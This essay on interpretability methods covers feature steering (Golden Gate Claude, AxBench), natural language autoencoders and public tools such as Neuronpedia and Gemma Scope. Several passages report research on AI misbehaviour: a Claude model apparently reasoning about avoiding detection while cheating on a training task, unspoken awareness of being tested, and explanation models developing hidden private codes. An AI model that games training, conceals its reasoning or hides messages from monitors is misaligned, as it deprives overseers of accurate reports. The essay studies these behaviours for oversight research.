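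A random sample of prompts is better than hand-picked cases because the researchers can't steer it towards the easy ones. With 20 random prompts, a method that produces a convincing story 25% of the time will do so at least three times in about 91% of samples. A method with a 5% rate will do so in about 8% of samples. The sample can't show whether the stories are true, so the researchers still need to test them.

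Held-out prompts guard against labels that fit only the examples used to choose them. Researchers often name a feature from the passages that activate it most, which are the examples that best support the label. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results, so a plausible label isn't enough. A fair test would use new passages, including some that nearly fit the label, such as passages about Utah for a "Colorado" neuron.

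Control interventions show whether an effect is specific to the feature. Researchers can steer with random features at the same strength, or apply the same change at the wrong word, as in the rhyme experiments. Labels need controls too, because if an agent can find "one main job" for random directions as often as for real neurons, its success with neurons is weak evidence that they have one. Tigges and colleagues include baselines of this kind.

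It also helps to compare an example with a simpler tool. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Examples of the best neurons alone would have shown that they can detect harmful text, but not how they compare with other methods.

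The researcher who printed the coloured backup transcript could put most of this in a caption. She might write that the "deception" feature was active in 31 of the 40 false reports and 12 of 200 true ones, and that she printed the clearest of the 31.

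## Feature-steered public models and what later tests of steering found

The best-known hand-picked example in interpretability was Anthropic's chatbot Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024 Anthropic turned up a single SAE feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, in Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time, and let the public talk to the result for 24 hours. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *Golden Gate Claude* that it suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican, and that its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels involved pouring the chocolate over the bridge.

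The demonstration was funny, and it worked. Researchers have since been testing whether steering also works well enough to be useful.

### How to fix a feature's value

Anthropic's researchers described the feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published the same week. They had trained SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The bridge feature came from the largest SAE, which had about 34 million features.

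Let h be the activation at one token. The SAE first calculates how active each feature is:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the SAE learned for feature i, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The SAE then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

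The copy is imperfect. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and replacing h with ĥ would throw the rest away. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps that avoid this:

1. Calculate the part of the activation that the SAE missed, e = h − ĥ.
2. Replace the chosen feature's activity, zₖ, with a fixed value c, and leave the other features alone.
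3. Rebuild the activation with the new value, and add e back.
4. Pass the result to the rest of the model, and do the same at every token.

Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the new activation is:

h′ = h + (c − zₖ)dₖ

Clamping a feature means fixing its activity at a chosen value on every word. Suppose the bridge feature never goes above 5 in ordinary text, and researchers clamp it at 50. On a word where its activity is already 4, they add 46 times the feature's direction. On the word "chocolate", where its activity is 0, they add 50 times that direction. The later layers then receive a very strong bridge signal on every word, whatever the user is asking about. Simple additive steering would add the same amount on both words.

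Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, and the model put a bridge into directions to a grocery store. Anthropic's announcement of the public chatbot doesn't give the clamping strength.

### What the demonstration showed and what Anthropic claimed

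Golden Gate Claude showed that the feature affects what the model writes, which is better evidence for the feature's label than a list of passages that activate it.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that it wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". It also made the stronger claim that steering, unlike asking the model to play a part or fine-tuning it, was "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit was precise in that it changed one direction at one layer, but its effects were broad enough to show up in a pretzel recipe.

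The chatbot also gave no evidence that steering works better than a prompt. Anyone can tell a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, and Anthropic published no comparison with a model given that instruction. Steering does work by a different mechanism, but users can't tell from that which method gives better answers.

It also didn't show that a similar feature exists for every concept an engineer might want to control. Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they were easy to interpret, and said that these examples weren't representative. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them. The bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, but its weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a feature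 after its strongest activations gives a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this feature is active.

The demonstration was not evidence of safety either. In the same paper, the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, and Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which they found unnerving. No company would offer a model steered this way to the public, even for a day, but the result is arguably more important than the bridge demonstration because it suggests that steering can push a model into behaviour its training had taught it to resist.

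### Anthropic's own test

Five months later, Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains that examples such as the bridge had led the researchers to think steering might be a promising way to change a model's outputs. To measure the effects, they steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested it on general knowledge and 11 kinds of social bias.

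For all 29 features, the model's general knowledge held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the original paper, the tenfold setting for the bridge was well outside the usable range, which would be a problem in a product though it wasn't in a joke.

Inside the range, steering did change bias scores, though often not the expected ones. Moving a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. (Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* describes an immigration feature that responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers,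 so the label gave no hint that the effect would be so small.)

Some of these surprises may be noise. The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 combinations. Even if steering had no effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 16 of them. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question and describe their estimates as noisy.

Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, gave the best results and tended to reduce bias on all nine dimensions of one benchmark. Turning the multiple-perspectives feature up to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy. But in a small side experiment, prompts changed the model's political answers about as selectively as steering did. Anthropic concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes.

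The study counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company had called the method surgical in May and in October published evidence that it often had unintended effects. The study also gives a plausible reason for these effects, which is that researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, but turning the feature up may not produce more text of that kind.

### AxBench

In January 2025 a benchmark called AxBench made the comparison that Golden Gate Claude had lacked. Its makers took 500 concepts from lists of SAE features and tried to get two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, to work each concept into answers to everyday requests. Another model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for answering the request (R) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

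Score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a reply that discussed the bridge but gave no recipe would get 0. The pretzel recipe might get 2 for the concept, 1 for answering the request and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the published scores alongside their own:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
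|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | No score listed |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for the purpose | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In the 2025 results, prompting ranked first and SAE features ranked last, behind even the difference between two averages, which doesn't require an SAE.

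There are two good objections to reading this as a verdict on SAEs. First, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, prompting has an unfair advantage because companies train these models to follow instructions. Second, the SAE scores depended on labels that another model had written, and some of those labels were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features of the 9B model by matching them to tags people had put on forum posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, steering then did about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting.

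Part of that improvement came from selection, because they kept only the 50 best matches for each forum. The result shows what good features can do, but is weaker evidence about a feature picked at random. It also makes Golden Gate Claude's success less surprising, since Anthropic had picked one with an unusually clear meaning from millions of features. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production.

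### An Eiffel Tower version of Llama

Late in 2025, an open-source project tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude using Llama 3.1 8B and the Eiffel Tower. It found a feature in a middle layer that clearly responded to the tower, but the right steering strength was hard to find because it depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 was needed to bring in the tower.

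The best overall steering strength was about twice the feature's maximum normal activity. Anything above about four times the maximum almost always produced gibberish, so Anthropic's tenfold setting would have been unusable in these tests. Claude 3 Sonnet may have stayed coherent at that setting because it was a more capable model or because the bridge feature was unusually robust, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

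On 400 requests, scored as in AxBench, the steered model got 0.44, while the same model with a plain instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower got 1.67. Clamping made the model mention the tower more often than simple addition did, and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering with eight tower features was only slightly better than using one.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found similar fragility when they tried to replicate Anthropic's paper on a Llama model. The basic method worked. Turning up a coffee feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But turning up a tennis feature changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only when they doubled the strength. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed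 it and prompted the model with a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

The later tests also strongly challenge Anthropic's usable range. A model might keep its general knowledge at a given steering strength because steering barely affects it. Changes in bias scores show that this wasn't true of every feature, but a range that preserves the model's general knowledge can still be useless for steering.

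### The best results of 2026

Heyman and Vandeputte asked why prompts work better. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changed them a lot at some words and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore added a gate that sets the strength separately for each word:

h′ = h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × v

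Here v is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned. The gate and the direction were trained together, at every layer, to imitate the changes a prompt makes. This method, shown in the last row of the table, beat prompting on both models, but the smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

This is the strongest result in favour of steering so far, but it doesn't support the kind used in Golden Gate Claude, because the method doesn't use an SAE and was trained to imitate prompts. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, and users may find it harder to override than a written instruction. In a test of formatting instructions, using a one-layer version alongside a prompt raised the 9B model's success rate from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

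*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, contains the strongest result against steering. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Besides checking whether the concept appeared, they measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on the other measures. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the other measures, put on a common scale, worsened by an average of 0.12.

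The two results are compatible, because AxBench doesn't count the damage that Yang and colleagues measured. The October result is more relevant to choosing a method for a product, but both models are small and date from 2024, and the average depends on how much weight one gives each kind of damage. A developer who needs a concept to appear very strongly, and doesn't need the model to do mathematics, might still choose steering.

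*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting when the target was broad, but that its success depended heavily on how specific the target was. Prompting worked about equally well however specific the target was. "Talk about the bridge" is a very broad target, so Anthropic had chosen a task that suits steering.

### A weak product and a useful instrument

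Most of these tests evaluate whether steering would make a good product feature that an operator could use to control a model's style or opinions. The steered model would then have to stay good at everything else, on requests nobody has foreseen. On the evidence so far, prompting is usually the better choice for this purpose.

A researcher who uses steering as an experimental instrument can accept a clumsy model, provided that they can tell what caused the change in its behaviour. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, researchers weakened directions connected with awareness of testing to find out how much that awareness had improved the results. A prompt would be a poor substitute, because telling a model that nobody is testing it may itself look suspicious.

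Side effects still matter in an experiment because they can cause misbehaviour by themselves. Yang and colleagues found that damage generally grew with steering strength, so researchers should publish the model's scores on ordinary tasks at the strength they used. The bias study is another reason for caution, because a feature with an innocent label can have large effects on something else, and a control with random features wouldn't reveal this.

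Steering is much older than Golden Gate Claude, the chatbot of May 2024, so the later audits of 2025 and 2026 did not necessarily grow out of that demonstration. Heyman and Vandeputte cite work on steering language models from 2020. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2023 claim that SAE features could steer a small model. A month before Golden Gate Claude, Conmy and Nanda reported in *Activation Steering with SAEs* that a single "anger" feature in GPT-2 XL worked better than an existing steering direction for anger. Some of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from pairs of prompts and didn't require an SAE.

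The public chatbot probably made little difference to the later audits, though the research behind it probably contributed to them. If Anthropic had published the paper without opening the chatbot, it would still have had the same researchers and software. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, was still writing about the interpretability team's priorities in December 2026, so staff could easily have carried knowledge of the method into later audits. The public run may have made managers more willing to pay for such work, but there is no public evidence of that.

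### Five markers of a showcase

Golden Gate Claude is a clear case of promotional use, and five of its characteristics can help readers recognise others. The concept was harmless and memorable. There was no baseline, such as the same model with a prompt. Nobody had said what would count as success or failure. The public run was short, which left outsiders little time to look for weaknesses. Finally, nobody identified a user whom the steered model helped with a task.

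The Eiffel Tower project makes a useful comparison, because it was also public and copied the idea so closely:

| Marker | Golden Gate Claude | Eiffel Tower version of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, memorable concept | Yes | Yes |
| No baseline | Yes | No, it had an unsteered model and a prompted one |
| No success measure | Yes | No, it had three scores on 400 requests |
| Short public run | Yes, 24 hours | No, the code is public |
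| No named user | Yes | Yes |

Like the earlier demonstration, the project uses a landmark and has no user, but readers could learn from it that the method did badly, so it is better described as an experiment with an amusing subject. The baseline and the success measure deserve the most weight. The choice of a harmless concept and the end of a public run matter less, because the choice is often just good manners and a company may have to end the run because of the expense. But nobody can learn how well a method works from a demonstration without a comparison or a way to fail.

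The markers apply to the public event, not to the research behind it. Templeton and colleagues measured how closely the bridge feature's activations matched its label by having another Claude model grade about 1,000 of them. Dismissing the paper because of the chatbot would also be a mistake.

### What showcases achieve

A showcase can teach an idea as a printed example does, and it also lets people try their own questions. The sentence "Researchers found the part of the model that represents the bridge and turned it up" fairly describes feature steering, and might convey it better than thousands of words about SAEs.

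Some evidence suggests that the idea spread beyond the field. Within a week, a neuroscience laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco retold the story as one of the most striking examples of the method (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, 2024). Seventeen months after the chatbot went offline, Willison (2025) responded to new work on steering pictures of faces by wondering what would happen if someone turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, evidently expecting his readers to get the joke.

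It is less clear what people learned from the chatbot. The organisers of one study group used it to introduce SAE research on their event page, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, soon after announcing that the techniques had scaled to large models "really well". The chatbot is weak evidence for that. Another reader understood the idea of steering but overestimated how well it had been shown to work. In *Extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a discussion skybrian started about the paper, this reader was amazed that researchers could turn down a feature for software bugs and have the model fix the code. skybrian replied that the researchers hadn't tested how well this worked.

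The clearest benefit was to research. The Eiffel Tower project began as an attempt to reproduce the chatbot, and it produced some of the measurements that Anthropic had left out. Without the chatbot, its authors would hardly have chosen to make a model keep mentioning a landmark. The project therefore depended counterfactually on the demonstration, although it was a research project and not a decision about a model.

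People often give recruitment as a reason for such demonstrations, and a day of talking to Golden Gate Claude plausibly made some students curious about interpretability. No one seems to have published a count of people who entered the field because of it. A laboratory could get a rough estimate by asking applicants what first interested them in the field, before mentioning the model.

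## Public tool releases as outreach, product and research infrastructure

Golden Gate Claude was online for a day, and nobody outside Anthropic could look inside it. Other public releases stay available, often with code that people can run on models of their own choosing. Such a release may bring a developer as much attention as a chatbot does, but it may also attract paying users or make new research possible. Each function needs its own measure:

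| Function | Measure | Figures that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | How many people it reached, and what they understood | Votes and page views |
| Product | Paying or returning users, and what the tool replaced for them | Sign-ups from people who try it once |
| Research infrastructure | Studies that researchers couldn't have done without it | Terabytes stored, features released, citations in passing |

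Infrastructure can be measured by counterfactual dependence, as decisions about models were, but the test is now whether a study would have been done without the tool. Researchers with enough money could rebuild almost any tool, so the test needs some common sense. A study should count if rebuilding the tool would have cost more than the study was worth.

### What Anthropic released in May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic published its paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the paired models that turn activations into text and back. The same day, it released a plain-language post, the training code, an interactive demo on the website Neuronpedia, and trained NLAs for several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). According to a commenter on the forum Hacker News, these open-weight models were Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B.

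In the demo from Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a visitor picks either the larger Gemma model or the Llama model, then types a message or loads a ready-made scenario, such as a rhyming poem or a secret word. Clicking a word brings up an explanation of the activation at that word.

### "Claude's thoughts" in the post and the paper

Anthropic describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text" in the title of its post, and writes in the post that NLAs "revealed" that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss what seems to be the same case, involving a script with a false macro variable, but write only that the explanations "suggest" such reasoning.

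The paper isn't always more careful than the post. In the abstract, the researchers refer to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. In the post, Anthropic calls the risk of wrong explanations the most important limitation and gives the invented quotation about a white jacket as an example. This warning comes near the end, after the success stories, but readers who finish the post will see it.

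Anthropic does not explain in the post where the explanations got their style. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to write by showing it summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a passage, and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The short paragraphs and topic headings persisted through all later training. When an explanation sounds like an inner monologue, it is partly because Opus 4.5 supplied the pattern. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post comparing the two documents, fairly criticizes Anthropic for leaving this out. Its complaint that Anthropic played down the cost is less fair, since Anthropic also lists cost as a limitation.

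The paper also better explains how limited the method is for checking its own explanations. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim by.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's most striking results are about Claude, while the tools it released are for other companies' models:

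| Part of the release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training code | Train a new NLA and see whether the method works |
| Trained NLAs for open models | Generate explanations and test them against the prompt |
| Language switching, misreported tool calls, the macro script | Read the excerpts that Anthropic chose |
| Rates of unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6 | Look for something similar in an open model |
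| The auditing game on Claude Haiku 3.5 | Repeat the design with an open model |

The released NLAs also differ from Claude's in their training data. Activations from chat conversations made up half of the reinforcement learning data for the released NLAs, while only about 5% of the corpus for Claude's was chat-like. A fault or strength in the released NLAs may therefore be absent from Anthropic's own.

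Outside researchers have already found faults in the released NLAs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding by Anurin that they largely summarise their input and rely heavily on made-up quotations. Another model's reconstructor could also use explanations of one model's activations, though this lost the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what the NLAs learned to write was apparently not specific to one model. The explanations could still describe processing that the models share, but explanations that only summarised the input text would give the same result.

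*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a released Qwen NLA and also trained verbalizers and reconstructors in an artificial setting where the researchers knew which claims were true. In that setting, the pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstructor depended on false wording. Anthropic had found little evidence of hidden codes in its own NLAs, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected the rebuilt activations. The two results are compatible because translation can preserve a false claim that serves as a code. For example, if a verbalizer always names the wrong king to signal a certain dynasty, the French translation will name the same wrong king.

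Anthropic's researchers thought a natural language autoencoder (NLA) would still work on a model after further training, but hadn't studied this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the University of Southern Denmark, tested this on four models and found that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. The paper also took models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original models' activations from theirs, and used an NLA to describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models.

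### How the release did on each measure

The release quickly drew attention. Anthropic's post had 295 points on Hacker News about a day after it was submitted, though people can upvote a post after reading only the headline. The evidence on whether readers understood the work is mixed. A blogger who compared the post with the paper concluded that explanations are leads that need independent confirmation, which is what Anthropic recommends. The Decoder explained the method accurately but used a headline saying that models were "faking their own reasoning traces". A model that suspects a test and doesn't mention it has left something out of its reasoning, which is different from faking it. The article also covers other research on written reasoning, but people who saw only the headline would have got the wrong idea about NLAs.

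Judging the release as a product makes little sense. The demo is free, and Neuronpedia's post on the Anthropic release gives a default API limit of 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. At that rate, a researcher could apply Anthropic's 50-token check for unspoken suspicion to at most 30 transcripts an hour, which is plenty for a small study but far too few for a company monitoring a busy model.

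The release has worked well as research infrastructure, although research depends on it less than it appears to. Studies of the released NLAs needed the release, but their findings are mainly about NLAs. The Danish secret-word experiment is a better example of the release serving as infrastructure because it uses NLAs to learn about another model.

Researchers could also have trained NLAs themselves once they had the code. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that cost about $1,700, not counting the earlier training stage or any failed runs. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, report that one volunteer trained experimental NLAs for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4GB of memory. A researcher named Chalnev had also developed a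 closely related method independently of Anthropic. Some of this research would therefore have happened without the release, though much of it would probably have come later and on smaller models.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site soon became a pixel-art game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin shut the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and turned the site into a general service for researchers. This is a rare case of someone giving up a popular form of outreach for something more useful.

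Neuronpedia now hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, including releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba. Visitors can search for features, steer models and trace circuits without their own graphics processor. The steering tool resembles Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, but users can choose any feature and see the normal and steered models' replies side by side. This is one of the comparisons Golden Gate Claude lacked, though users who want to compare steering with a prompt have to write the prompt themselves.

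Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Decode Research (which operates it), Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic. Anthropic therefore helps to pay for a site that displays its research, but there is little sign that this makes Neuronpedia reluctant to criticise Anthropic's tools. Ten days after the NLA release, the site's staff made "confabulation" their word of the day and asked for benchmarks that aren't easy to game. They also host data from AxBench, the benchmark on which SAE steering scored far below prompting.

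The best public figure for Neuronpedia's usage is a record of 100,000 API calls in a day, which Lin (2025) announced in June in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. A single script can make thousands of calls, so the figure gives little idea of how many people use the site. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* names a study that used the site, on interpreting circuits automatically through probe prompting, but the study may not have depended on it.

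### Gemma Scope and circuit tracing

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open Gemma models. The second version covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they built it in response to a surge of research using SAEs.

Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, count over 64 million features and transcoder units that visitors can browse. Neither figure measures use, but the first shows why the release matters, since hardly any university could have made a replacement.

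AxBench took both its concepts and its SAE features from the original Gemma Scope. Some of the best-known evidence against steering with SAE features therefore relied on a release meant to encourage work with SAEs. Good infrastructure makes such findings possible, even if a developer that cares only about publicity would regard them as a failure.

In 2025 two members of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built an open-source library for making attribution graphs with Anthropic's method. By mid-June, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated almost 5,000 graphs. At first the site could make them only for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, using transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope.

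*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a project that depended on these graphs. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, borrowed a technique from systems biology that looks for recurring patterns of connections in a network, and applied it to existing attribution graphs. Training transcoders first would have been a lot of work for a side project. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, extended attribution graphs to attention. Its graphs can help explain why a feature makes the model attend from one word to another, which Anthropic's original graphs left out.

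### Goodfire's steering product

Goodfire tried to sell the kind of feature steering that Golden Gate Claude had demonstrated for free. In November 2024 it offered developers a demo and an API for finding SAE features in a language model and turning them up or down. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that a business with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts, and that a customer-service agent could offer bigger discounts when a feature indicated that the customer was angry.

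Goodfire wrote that steering "enhances rather than replaces prompting", but it also argued that prompts often force binary choices while steering allows gradual control. Its evidence was a chart of how reply length changed as developers turned up conciseness. The chart didn't compare steering with prompts that ask for a specific length, such as 50 or 100 words. Two months later, AxBench compared steering with prompting on other tasks, and SAE steering did badly.

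Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, and said the money would help develop its "flagship interpretability platform", Ember. The funding showed investors' confidence in the company, but not whether customers would keep using the product. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 post saying it had deprecated the SAE demo and the API, without giving a reason there. Weak demand is an obvious guess, but companies also drop products that sell fairly well so they can work on something more promising.

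Goodfire's business now seems closer to custom engineering than to selling a tool with sliders. The personal-data filter for Rakuten is the best-documented example, and Goodfire's research from early 2026 includes discovering new materials and using features as training rewards to reduce hallucinations. One part of the earlier work is still in use. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", so researchers can study its features for free.

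### Whether released tools return to developers

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before releasing NLAs publicly, so the release can't explain that use. Better evidence of a release's effect would be a developer adopting something that outsiders made or discovered.

Some research on open models is at least moving in that direction. Bazzani and Mossing changed the NLA recipe to draw on several layers and positions, averaged activations so that covering long transcripts would take less compute, and added training for factual accuracy. These changes address several of the main complaints about NLAs. Mossing also co-wrote the original paper, which should make it easy for the improvements to reach Anthropic, if they haven't already.

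Another example is the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that lists the concepts a model represents at each word. Neuronpedia extended it to ten more open models within days of its release in July 2026. In November, Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, used readouts from the lens to choose neurons for safety experiments on open-weight models. They found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

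People can also bring ideas into a company. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method as an Anthropic Fellow, and Anthropic later used it in audits of its most capable models. But this is better evidence for the value of fellowships than for the value of public releases.

Gemma Scope doesn't look like a preview of Google's own safeguards, which makes Google the strongest case against treating public tool releases as product infrastructure. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and hopes the release will be useful to the community. János Kramár worked both on Gemma Scope 2 and on the misuse probes that Google deployed for Gemini, which don't need an SAE. Google therefore had people who knew both kinds of tool well, and it used probes in its product. It may have had good reasons, since a probe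 takes little compute and a production system has to check for only one thing.

Anthropic runs monitors that turn activations into text, and Lindsey adds that investigations of recent incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking", so the company has uses for such methods. It is harder to find a public case in which an outside user discovered something with a released tool and a developer then changed how it monitors or audits its own models. Lindsey's warning that the tools are not yet reliable enough is consistent with what outsiders found about false explanations, but Anthropic had already reported that problem in May.

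Outsiders also study different models from the ones developers most need to understand. Neuronpedia displays attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's paper, but visitors can't make new ones, because that would require access to Claude's activations. The largest model with a released NLA is Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024. If an outsider shows that NLAs invent quotations when they describe Llama, Anthropic can reply that its own NLAs are better, and nobody outside the company can check. The Danish finding that quality fell most noticeably on the largest model is a reason not to assume that results carry over to bigger ones.

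Customers and auditors can at least ask the questions that *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* suggests: which layer the developer's NLA reads, whether staff ran it where the behavioural tests had found something, and whether its output has ever been used as a reward in training. The last question is especially important because a model rewarded for harmless-looking explanations might learn to produce them whatever it was doing. A developer could go further without releasing weights by letting an outside group choose transcripts to submit and see every resulting explanation, including the dull and false ones.

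## Influence that cannot be traced to a single decision

Some influence would go undetected whatever a customer or an auditor asked. An engineer who has spent two years studying model internals may write a better behavioural test because of it, and nobody will record why. Research can also change what people in a field take for granted, so that they act on an idea without remembering where they got it. If interpretability mostly helps developers in these ways, a reader who looks for dated decisions based on specific findings will keep concluding that it does very little.

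In late 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about the closely related question of how people in the field should choose what to work on.

### Curiosity and chosen tasks

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, gave a workshop talk that December responding to the "pragmatic" approach of Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), lists three motives for interpretability research: catching models that hide what they know, helping people learn from AI, and finding out what thinking is. Bau considers the second the most important, but he defends the third in the talk.

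He makes his argument with a story about glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making useful lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve a Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, though nobody had a practical reason to look there, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

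Galileo is a hand-picked example, and few talks are given about people who looked through a good instrument and found nothing interesting. A reader also objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the post.

Orgad and colleagues cite Bau for the view that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful action. Bau goes further in his post. He thinks questions about thought and meaning are worth answering even without a practical reason. On that view, a finding that never affects a decision can still be a complete success.

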